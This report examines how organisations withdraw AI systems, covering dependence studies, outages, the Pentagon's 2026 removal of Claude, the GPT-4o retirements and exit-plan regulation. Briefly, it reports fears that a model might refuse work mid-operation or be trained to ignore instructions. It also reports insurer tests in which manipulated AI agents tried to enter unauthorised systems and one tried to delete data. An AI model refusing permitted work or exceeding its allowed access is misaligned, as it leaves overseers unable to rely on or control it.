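GitHub records show what developers produced but not how they coped. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea who tried to go without them for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a junior software developer, a private English teacher, a DJ and an online content creator. They wrote diary entries when they felt the urge to use a chatbot, at least five times a day, and gave an interview afterwards. Those who found it hard to abstain could install software that blocked the sites. The researchers excluded an eleventh participant for not following the rules.

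Participants put off tasks until they could use AI again, or gave them up. One stopped polishing the English in her emails to her professor. They often underestimated how long a job would take without AI, and the teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work late. Searching the web felt laborious because they had to think up keywords and combine the results themselves. Several were reluctant to ask a colleague for fear of being a nuisance, but two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot.

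They also described benefits. They understood their work better and felt it was their own because they had worked through the reasoning themselves. Since they could get less done, they had to decide what mattered. Some, including the junior developer, who called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", realised that they had been giving AI the central tasks of their profession.

The study of ten volunteers identified problems that a manager would not have thought of, such as people being too embarrassed to ask each other for help, but it was too small to show how common those problems are. It also did not measure how much work anyone completed. The volunteers may have had an easier time than most heavy users would, as one said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. An emergency shutdown at a hospital or bank could happen during a busy week.

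Everyone in the study knew that the chatbots would be back on the fifth day, so it was sensible to postpone work. After a permanent withdrawal, the postponed work becomes part of the shortfall. If staff know when a department's readiness test ends, they may get through it by leaving the hardest cases until afterwards. The department should therefore count postponed work too, and could withhold the end date from staff.

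The difficulty in estimating time is another reason to test staff instead of asking them how they would manage without the system.

### What software engineers expect

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model*, put such a question to 119 people who work in software. They asked them to imagine arriving at work one day to find that ChatGPT, Copilot and similar tools were unavailable, and to say how this would affect their tasks. They also asked how often people felt restless or irritable when they could not use AI, and whether they had tried to use it less and failed.

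People mostly described what the researchers call functional dependence, meaning AI had become a routine part of the job because it saved time. Many turned to it before looking at documentation or asking a colleague, though they still checked what it produced. Signs of addiction were less common. People who reported them mostly had trouble limiting their use or felt attached to the tool, but had not lost control. This fits the earlier distinction between dependence and addiction.

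The survey is weaker evidence about withdrawal than the diary study because its participants only imagined losing AI, and only for a single day, which most people can get through by doing something else. The researchers recruited mainly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and did not try to estimate how common these habits are among engineers in general.

The habit of asking AI before colleagues may matter more than the survey's findings on mood. If an engineering team loses its AI, its members will have to answer each other's questions, and they may be out of practice. However, Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers reviewed and discussed each other's work more once ChatGPT had returned. With AI, people may ask each other fewer simple questions but have more time for longer discussions.

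### Outages

There is still little evidence on what AI outages do to organisations, although outages ought to be a good source of it. Nobody chooses when they happen, they affect experts doing their normal jobs, and they have become fairly frequent. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company whose network many websites rely on, disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. Oh and colleagues cite news reports of how heavily workers relied on AI, but they give no measurements of the work lost.

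A researcher could study an outage much as the Italian studies treated the ban, by comparing organisations that used the failed AI system with similar ones that used a different system. The Cloudflare failure would be a poor choice because it also took down other websites. A programmer who got little done that day may have been held up by losing access to a code library rather than a chatbot. A fault confined to one AI provider would give a cleaner comparison.

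Even a clean comparison could show only the size of the initial shortfall, not how long it would last, because an outage ends before anyone has relearned a skill, hired help or found another way to do the work. An outage may also stop more work than a permanent withdrawal would on its first day, since many people wait when a system is likely to return within hours.

Organisations can study this themselves. Each time its AI system fails, a radiology department could record how many scans it read during the outage, which ones it left unread, how many mistakes it later found and how long the backlog took to clear. Staff cannot prepare for an unannounced failure or choose a quiet day for it, so it is in some ways a more realistic test than a planned drill. After a few outages at different times of the week, the department would have a rough measure of its capacity without AI, at almost no extra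 cost.

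## Organisations that withdrew an AI system

In 2026 the US Defense Department spent about seven months removing Anthropic's Claude from its systems. Unlike an organisation waiting out an outage, it had to rebuild a good deal. Press reports give a fairly full timetable, but most rely on officials and contractors with an interest in how the withdrawal was perceived, and none gives figures for errors, delays or backlogs. The case is therefore better evidence of how a large organisation withdraws an AI system than of how much disruption this causes.

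### Stopping at once for some, six months for others

The department insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, arguing that the law and the military should set the limits. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that mass surveillance violates people's rights and that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

Claude was the first advanced AI model on the military's classified networks, where it helped sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets, according to 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese article that draws on the BBC's reporting. The department used it for intelligence analysis through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform.

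In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that one official had conceded that the military could not quickly replace Claude because rival companies were behind in specialised government uses. A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that another official expected disentangling from Claude to be very painful.

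Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he became alarmed in January, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. The company described the question as routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the software refused to work during the next raid. After he told Defense Secretary Hegseth, the department's leaders realised how dependent they were on one supplier, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*.

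On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and others in its position six months, as Ma reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth announced that military contractors had to stop doing business with Anthropic at once, though the company would keep serving the department itself, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Most civilian agencies and all military contractors therefore had to withdraw abruptly, while the department could do so gradually.

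Contractors also got a six-month phase-out when Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Air Force Times. By then some firms had already acted on the earlier, stricter terms. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes an investor whose companies were replacing Claude because they had large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements very strictly.

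One of the department's reasons for leaving was Michael's fear that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation, and this favoured a gradual withdrawal. Switching Claude off at once, with no replacement and a war with Iran under way, would have caused the interruption he wanted to prevent. An organisation that leaves a supplier because it fears losing access is usually better off keeping the system until a replacement works.

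But Michael also worried that a rogue developer could corrupt the model or train it to ignore instructions. Every extra week of use would have prolonged that risk. The department's decision to keep Claude for six months during wartime suggests that it thought sabotage was unlikely in the short term, or at least less harmful than losing the system.

### From February to October

In early March the military was still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department would need more than a month to begin moving off its Anthropic products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

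Parts of the military had their own timetables. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In July, TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline.

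By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

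The department stopped using Anthropic's tools in early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried a BBC story of 5 October. 吳 gave the end of August as the target, so the department finished about five weeks late, though it still moved quickly for such a large organisation.

Michael did not say what the 90 per cent was a share of. If it was the number of systems, the remaining tenth could still have included some of the most important work. The first nine-tenths took 195 days. At that average pace, the last tenth would have taken 22 more days and ended on 2 October, very close to when it did. Because the department had moved little in the first weeks, it must have gone faster than average later, so the last tenth was probably slower than the tenths just before it. That would fit the pattern of organisations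 doing the easy part of a taper first.

The deadline was also tight given how long the usual procedures take. Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to rebuild parts of its software around another model. Replacements also needed certification for military networks. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

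The department took about seven months. Saunders may have had ordinary procedures in mind, while Vincent describes the move as fast-tracked. It would be useful to know whether the department saved time by adding staff or by testing less. A new model can make different mistakes from the old one, and mistakes in software that helps choose targets can kill people.

### Who delayed, and why

Two claims about the withdrawal come from the Reuters story of 19 March, which was based partly on anonymous interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors.

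An official said that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done, such as searching large sets of data. This is one person's account, given three weeks after the order, and it does not show how many people worked this way or for how long. It suggests that part of the department had a shortfall, or at least worked more slowly, before the replacements arrived.

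The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to "slow-roll" the six-month phase-out of Claude, betting that Anthropic and the government would reach an agreement before the six months were up. Contractors were deciding whether to switch quickly to a rival or withdraw in a way that would let them return to Claude if the Pentagon reinstated it.

Some Pentagon staff were slow to stop using Claude for a more practical reason. A technologist said they were in the middle of using it to build workflows (series of automated tasks). Developers would also lose AI agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data. Like patients whose doctors impose a taper, these people had not chosen to stop, and some thought the decision was a mistake. According to one contractor, career IT staff hated it because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI.

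Open defiance seems to have been rare. One official said that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over the issue. The firms that dropped Claude within days of the announcement had contracts to lose, while an official who quietly let a project run for another month risked much less, particularly if nobody was checking. A department can report that it has begun its phase-out and change almost nothing, so an organisation that wants to know whether its staff are complying should count the requests that still reach the old system.

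The decision to delay also turned out to be fairly reasonable. Later in March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked enforcement of the measures against Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). An agency that had removed its Claude-based systems on 27 February would have done work that was no longer required within about a month.

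When an order to withdraw an AI system is contested, an organisation can sensibly disconnect the system before dismantling the software around it, so that it can resume using the system if a court overturns the order. This may look much like stalling to outsiders, but the difference is whether use of the system is falling in the meantime.

### Conflicting accounts of the removal

By September, the people involved were describing the withdrawal very differently.

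| | Emil Michael, 10 September | People speaking anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| When Maven stopped using Claude | "Months ago" | Claude still did this kind of work until early October, including for operations against Iran |
| How the withdrawal went | "Been great" | Removing a system this deeply embedded is painful |
| How the replacements compare | Maven's users much prefer newer versions of ChatGPT, and Grok is faster than either | Claude is the best, and Grok often answers the same question inconsistently (March) |

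The disagreement about Maven matters most because it concerns whether the military was still relying on Claude in a war. Michael said that all Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier. According to 吳, several sources told the BBC that Claude remained in use until early October for the tasks it had done in the military's main intelligence and data systems.

Both accounts could be roughly right. Palantir might have switched Maven's standard model in early summer while some units kept using older workflows, or Claude might have been doing similar analysis in a system outside Maven. Michael said that about a tenth of the work still had to move. But he spoke of all the Maven work, which leaves little room for exceptions, so one of the accounts may be wrong.

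Each side had reasons to give a slanted account. Michael had taken a leading part in the dispute and was defending the withdrawal while a court considered the case. The BBC's sources may have preferred Claude, or wanted to embarrass the department. Records of which model answered each request would settle the question, but nobody has published them. An organisation can avoid this kind of argument by defining withdrawal at the start as, say, 30 days without any requests to the system.

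The views on quality are easier to reconcile. The contractor who praised Claude spoke in March, and Michael spoke in September, after OpenAI had released newer models. Neither cited a test. A former defence official told the BBC that removal would hurt, making the general point that embedded systems are not "plug and play". That can be true even if the replacement ends up better.

### Two courts, two answers

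Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, six months after the order. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that officials had no clear basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She struck down one of the two designations against Anthropic and blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from all business with the company.

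Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which kept Claude out of the Pentagon. Only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear a challenge to that designation. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority thought the department had acted reasonably, and took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

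Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect alongside the new one. The two courts applied different laws, so the government could lose one case and win the other.

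Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that 17 former national security officials from both parties filed a brief in support a week later, warning that the ruling threatened all defence contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

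If Anthropic eventually wins, the department may still not return to Claude. It has rebuilt Maven around other models and certified them, and its staff have learned to use them, so going back would mean another expensive move. The timing of a court challenge therefore matters for any organisation under a similar order, because a victory may change very little in practice after the last workflow has moved.

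### Replacing one AI with several others

Michael's main lesson was that the department should never have relied on one model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, he said, the military would have been stuck with an inferior tool. He had said in March that he wanted several companies on the same terms because he needed redundancy.

In February the department was also using ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, but only on unclassified systems, according to Axios. These models could not take over classified work. A second model is a useful fallback only if it already has the necessary approval and connections, and has recently done some of the real work. A hospital would have much the same problem with a spare AI system that had never read any of the hospital's scans.

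Michael also acknowledged that Anthropic had become so embedded partly because other AI companies had been slower to send engineers to work alongside their customers. Help from Anthropic's engineers made adoption easier, but such help can leave important knowledge with the supplier. An organisation that wants to be able to switch needs some staff of its own who understand how the system fits into the work.

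The department replaced Claude with other AI. Apart from the report about Excel, there is little sign that people took back the work Claude had been doing. Reliance on AI may even have grown. At a defence conference in September, one official with access to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, said staff could not bring in a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

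Another official, who paid for Claude at home, was less impressed with the platform and claimed to get as much done with Claude in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features more than the models, since GenAI.mil could not build agents or work inside an email inbox. Nothing in the official's reported comments shows that government work was going through the private account. But if staff believe that a banned tool is anything like 12 times as fast, some will be tempted to use it.

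Substitution made sense for the department because it objected to one supplier's terms rather than to AI in general. Financial regulators also worry about organisations relying too heavily on a single provider. With several models, the department can move a lost model's work to the others, which greatly reduces the shortfall if they have enough spare capacity.

Having several suppliers offers much less protection against a problem they share. In February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would seek the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as Anthropic, according to Ma. OpenAI then reached a deal with the Pentagon, but a future dispute over similar limits could involve more than one company. If a law ruled out the whole class of models, the department would need people who could do the analysis themselves, and nothing in the public record suggests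 that the 2026 withdrawal prepared staff to do this.

The order of 27 February required some agencies to stop using Claude immediately and gave others six months. Researchers might have used this difference to study how the speed of withdrawal affected the agencies' work, but Lin's injunction interrupted the comparison within weeks. The department also got more time because it depended more on Claude, so the groups differed from the start. The case does show that a fixed deadline, strong political pressure and well-funded replacements can get a deeply embedded system out in about seven months. An organisation without those replacements may not be able to do the same.

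### GPT-4o, with and without notice

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, the first time without warning. It removed the model, along with other older ones, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In late January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February, and it did.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 Japanese and English posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's removal in August. Users often described the model as a trusted partner or even a boyfriend, and the Japanese posts expressed more attachment than the English ones. *“Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human”* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that people resisted mainly because they had built the model into their work or had come to see it as a companion.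 Lai concluded that taking away users' choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about their rights.

An organisation could learn from this to tell staff early and to let them influence how the withdrawal happens, even if they cannot prevent it. After a reversal like the one in August, when protests brought a system back within days, people have good reason to expect the same next time, much like the official who bet on a settlement with Anthropic. A manager should therefore decide what would justify restoring a system before switching it off, and should not treat the number of complaints as a reason.

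The second removal's success cannot be credited to the two weeks' notice, because too much else had changed since the first. Users had had six months to try the newer models, and OpenAI had improved them. By January, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. If that figure counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, it probably understates the model's popularity among those who could. Even so, most people had stopped using it before the notice arrived, so the months between the two removals worked rather like an unplanned gradual withdrawal.

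Both studies also drew on people who had posted about their feelings, so they cannot show how the typical user reacted. The withdrawal of a consumer product is only partial evidence about critical functions. Someone who loses a favourite chatbot may be upset or work more slowly, but usually no patient or bank customer is waiting for the result. ChatGPT users could also switch to a newer OpenAI model the same day. Businesses that had built GPT-4o into their own software could keep using it through the company's programming interface, so the organisations with the most to lose did not have to withdraw it.

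### Waymo leaves the freeway

An organisation can abruptly stop using an AI system in one part of a function and keep using it in the rest, as Waymo did with its driverless taxis. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), but a week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

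Waymo could withdraw from freeways overnight because passengers lost little. They could take a slower route through the city or find a human driver, and plenty of people can drive on a freeway. The restriction was also easy to enforce because Waymo controls where its cars go. A radiology department would find it harder to stop staff from consulting an AI system on one type of scan if the same program remained available for another.

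A partial halt works only if the fault is confined to the part that was halted. City streets also have construction sites and police roadblocks, so Waymo's cars could make similar mistakes there, although they would usually be moving more slowly. A hospital that stopped using its AI on chest scans after a serious error would have to check whether the same weakness affected the AI's readings of other scans.

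Waymo had also paused freeway rides earlier in 2026 and then resumed them. The second pause suggests that either the first fixes were incomplete or the cars had encountered a new problem. Organisations that stop part of a function usually hope to resume it, so they need criteria for when to resume as well as when to stop.

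## What laws and official guidance require of an exit plan

Some rules let a regulator, a provider or a user stop an AI system, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Other rules require organisations to keep operating after a system stops. The two can conflict, for example when an order allows three weeks for a change that takes three months.

### Orders to stop

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict duties for high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.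 Under Article 20, a provider whose system breaks the Act's rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it.

The Act uses "withdraw" more narrowly than this report does. Withdrawing a system under the Act means keeping it from reaching new customers, so a hospital that already has the system loses it only if the provider disables or recalls it.

None of these three articles requires anyone to weigh the danger of the system against the harm of stopping it. The safe state in Article 14 refers to the AI system, not to the work it was doing, so software that reads chest scans can halt safely while 300 patients a week wait for a result.

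When an authority finds that a system is dangerous and breaks the Act, Article 79 lets it set a deadline of no more than 15 working days for fixing or recalling the system. That leaves very little time for a taper. In the earlier model, which uses an invented learning rate, a department could complete a matched taper in three weeks only if its staff could already do about 74 per cent of the work. EU product-safety law normally gives the organisations concerned at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the case is urgent. A hospital should use that time to tell the authority how many scans would go unread.

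The Act allows more time when it changes the rules for everyone. Its bans on practices such as social scoring took effect six months after the Act came into force. Most systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin are exempt from them until someone significantly changes the systems' design. The difference makes sense because a system that an authority has found to be dangerous probably does more harm per week than one that merely predates a new rule.

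The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation should check which date now applies to its system.

The US government requires its agencies to stop using high-impact AI systems that fall short of minimum practices, such as testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. The White House budget office set this rule in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to adopt the practices. High-impact AI means AI that is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

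Unlike the three articles of the EU Act, the memorandum allows for the harm that compliance could do. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. An agency whose benefit payments would stop without an AI system could use a waiver to keep the system running. However, the officer works for the agency that wants to keep the system, and so may have the same reasons for delay as a department manager who puts off a readiness test.

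### Rules for carrying on

The strongest rules on coping when a system stops are in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the service its clients receive. It must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the service to another supplier or in-house, and have its exit plans "sufficiently tested".

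Article 30 of DORA nearly gives firms a right to withdraw gradually. Contracts for these functions must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere. This helps a bank whose supplier wants to end the contract. It helps little if the supplier has gone bankrupt or a court has ordered the system off, and a bank leaving because the system leaks customers' records will not want to keep using it for several more months. The exit rules also cover only bought-in services, so a bank that built its own fraud model needs to plan for losing it under DORA's more general business continuity rules.

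Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, has published guidance on applying DORA to AI. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the guidance covers exit strategies, the portability of models and data, and regular tests of contingency scenarios. It also calls for secure uninstallation, so that nobody can misuse removed AI systems or outdated versions. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm expects supervisors to treat it as a benchmark.

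Uninstalling a system makes it harder for staff to slip back into using it, because old logins stop working, but it also means a bank can't go back to the system if staff turn out not to be ready to work without it. If the system is safe enough to keep in reserve, the bank should leave uninstalling it until last.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities around the world, has produced the most detailed international guidance on AI in finance. It published a draft of twelve voluntary "sound practices" on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. In Practice 12, which covers outside suppliers, the FSB recommends exit strategies for important and risky uses. These may include another AI provider or "the ability to continue providing a given AI-enabled service manually".

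One of the draft's own case studies suggests how hard it could be to provide a service manually. A large insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Underwriters used to take a day on a simple case and two or three days on a complex one. An AI system now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review it. If the insurer lost the system, the underwriters would have to write roughly 190 assessments every working day, for sales staff who are used to getting them almost at once.

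Older software is an easier fallback. In another of the FSB's examples, a lender checks a new machine-learning model by running it alongside its previous non-AI model and comparing the results. While both models are running, the lender also has a working replacement that staff know how to use.

Power stations, waterworks and factories rely on operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from the US and six allied countries, have issued voluntary guidance on adding AI to these systems. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), recommends failsafe mechanisms that return a process to "traditional automation or manual" control. It also advises operators to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems, and to update their existing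 safety and incident plans with ways to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need when it fails. They suggest training people to check the AI's output in other ways, such as with a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They also list keeping people trained for an emergency as a benefit of human oversight. This benefit is doubtful if oversight mostly means approving recommendations, since the industrial operators Bainbridge described lost their skills while supervising machines.

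The guidance includes a fictional example of a company deciding whether to buy an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company wants 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. It sets requirements for data, security and false alarms, but none for scheduling maintenance without the system. The best time to add one would be before the purchase, while the people who schedule maintenance are still there.

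| | How work continues | Testing | Staff skills | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Another supplier or in-house | Exit plans must be "sufficiently tested" | Not mentioned in the exit rules | Yes |
| BaFin's guidance | Exit strategies, with portable models and data | Regular tests of contingency scenarios | Competence in AI | No |
| FSB's draft | Another AI provider or manual service | Firms explore joint scenario tests with AI providers | Skills to adopt and oversee AI | No |
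| CISA's guidance | Older automation or manual control | Mostly tests of the AI itself | Training to stay competent alongside AI | No |

### Who holds the switch

The FSB's draft uses "kill switch" for any mechanism that lets people halt or constrain an AI system. Its examples range from a complete shutdown, which firms can use on trading algorithms, to a graduated handover from the AI to people. The draft allows for both abrupt and gradual withdrawal but does not explain how to choose between them.

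A firm may well need plans for both abrupt and gradual withdrawal. The FSB's final report, published on 15 October, describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they were not allowed to use. One agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Somebody has to stop an agent like that within seconds, but there is time for a handover when a fraud model gets slightly less accurate each month.

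The switch is useful only if someone has the authority to use it and knows that they do. The EU AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The FSB's draft recommends that firms document who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. It also recommends that monitoring after launch be done by people who did not help to build the system, and who therefore have less reason to protect the project.

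*Response to Consultation*, by EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations manage AI, proposes going further with AI agents. A named person would be accountable for each class of action an agent can take, so that a firm could find the right person within minutes when something goes wrong. At a bank, one person might be responsible for the agent's power to block cards and another for its power to close accounts. This would also make it easier to remove one power and leave the rest in place.

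Suppliers sometimes control whether AI features run. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise operators to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be turned on or off, and to keep that control themselves. Operators should also ask whether the product can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud. Otherwise a waterworks could be unable to turn off a faulty feature, or could lose one it needs because the supplier turned it off.

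Whoever uses the switch also needs to know what will happen to the work. When a bank turns off the AI that screens its payments, its software must either release the payments unchecked or hold them until someone checks them. Releasing them increases the risk of fraud, while holding them could leave people without their wages by the afternoon. The bank should make that choice in advance, perhaps releasing small payments and holding large ones. It should also have analysts on call at night if the person with the switch is on call then.

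### The missing check on skills

EthicAI argues that several practices in the FSB's draft set the right standard but give firms no way to verify that they meet it. It also identifies a gap in the draft's list of risks, because exit strategies can rely on manual service, but the practices on human oversight and suppliers include no check that people can still provide it. EthicAI recommends periodic "AI-off" drills for critical work, registers of where the firm depends on AI, and checks that staff have kept their abilities. AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* similarly argues that firms should "demonstrate, not assume" that their fallback still exists. It proposes periodically testing staff without AI, much as the draft already recommends monitoring the performance of AI models.

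The draft lists manual service and a second AI provider as options, so a firm could follow it without any plan for manual work. Even a firm that chose manual service would not have to show that it could deliver it. The draft does recommend that firms assess whether the people who oversee AI do so effectively, and that boards review staff skills as AI takes on more critical work. A firm could still pass both checks with analysts who are good at catching the AI's mistakes but too slow to do the work themselves.

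AI Standards Lab overstates how certain the loss of skill is. Relying partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, it concludes that adopting AI directly reduces people's ability to do the work manually, but the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no such decline among experienced doctors. Uncertainty about whether skills last is still a reason to test them. AI Standards Lab is also concerned that junior staff may never learn the work, a problem that testing today's senior staff would not reveal.

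EthicAI also argues that staff across the banking industry may lose the same skills at the same time, because banks use many of the same AI products and have redesigned their work in similar ways. If a major provider then fails, many banks at once will need people who can do the work manually. A single bank can hire retired fraud analysts or send work to a contractor, but this becomes harder when fifty banks are competing for the same people.

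EthicAI sells assessments of AI, so it could profit from stricter checks, although it says that firms' own managers and auditors could carry them out. UK Finance, which represents British banks and other financial firms, broadly supported the draft because the FSB presented it as a set of options that firms could apply in proportion to their needs, and it asked the FSB to keep to that approach throughout the final report. A compulsory drill for every use of AI would be wasteful, because firms don't need to practise working without a tool that summarises meetings, for example. A drill for payments or fraud checks is easier to justify, because customers would suffer if the fallback failed.

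The FSB changed its text after the consultation. According to DIGIT, the final report identifies workforce deskilling as a risk, which the draft's section on risks did not, and covers AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers in more detail. DIGIT's summary of the twelve practices does not mention unaided tests or drills, but it gives each practice only one sentence and may have left them out. The practices remain voluntary, and the FSB suggests more extensive safeguards for large firms and those using AI in critical functions.

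According to EthicAI, the guidelines that Singapore's financial regulator proposed in November 2025 treat relying on automated results without meaningful oversight as a separate risk, and call for oversight that allows for people's tendency to trust machines too much. This should help staff notice errors while the AI is running, but it would not by itself show whether they could take over the work.

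### Plans that nobody has rehearsed

Very little public evidence shows that organisations have tested their plans for leaving an AI system before needing to use them. DORA requires financial firms to test exit plans but not to publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether a bank has rehearsed its exit thoroughly or only discussed it in one meeting.

The FSB's draft has a case study of how some international banks manage their AI suppliers. The banks request standard disclosures, investigate suppliers before buying, watch for new AI features, schedule reassessments and update their contracts. These steps are sensible, but the case study does not mention any bank rehearsing its exit from a supplier.

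Banks run exercises involving AI, but a bank can do well in one without learning how it would manage if its own AI disappeared, because the exercise may test for a different danger. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a British forum of public bodies and financial firms, maintains a library of severe but plausible disruptions for firms to practise handling, and added AI scenarios in 2026. In the one the FSB describes, a criminal uses AI to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts and commit theft and fraud.

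The form of the exercise also matters. In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through what they would do. This can reveal that nobody has the supplier's emergency number or that two departments plan to borrow the same ten analysts, but only having those analysts do real cases without the AI would show that they now take twice as long over each one.

Some losses take longer than a day to appear. At one large bank described in the FSB's draft, an AI agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the rules that detect card fraud. Human analysts approve every new rule. If the bank switched the agent off, the existing rules would keep working and the first day would probably go well. Problems would appear later, as criminals changed their methods and the analysts had to spot the new patterns themselves. To test this, the bank could ask analysts to write the rules for one type of fraud over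 several months, without seeing the agent's proposals, and then compare how much fraud their rules and the agent's rules caught.

An exit test should also cover any second provider named in the plan, since the Pentagon's other models were not ready for classified work when it decided to drop Claude. A bank could do this by sending its second provider some real work every month.

### Models that no supplier can switch off

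Most of these rules assume that a supplier runs the AI system and can stop providing it. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot retire a copy that a company already has, which protects the company from a sudden loss of access. A government can still ban the model, and the company then has to find and replace every copy, including any that its staff have modified or its suppliers have built into their products.

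On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees argued in a report that American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is a security risk, and that removing the models later would take years. Companies are adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The report's examples include Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Record. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure now, and to build up American open models as alternatives.

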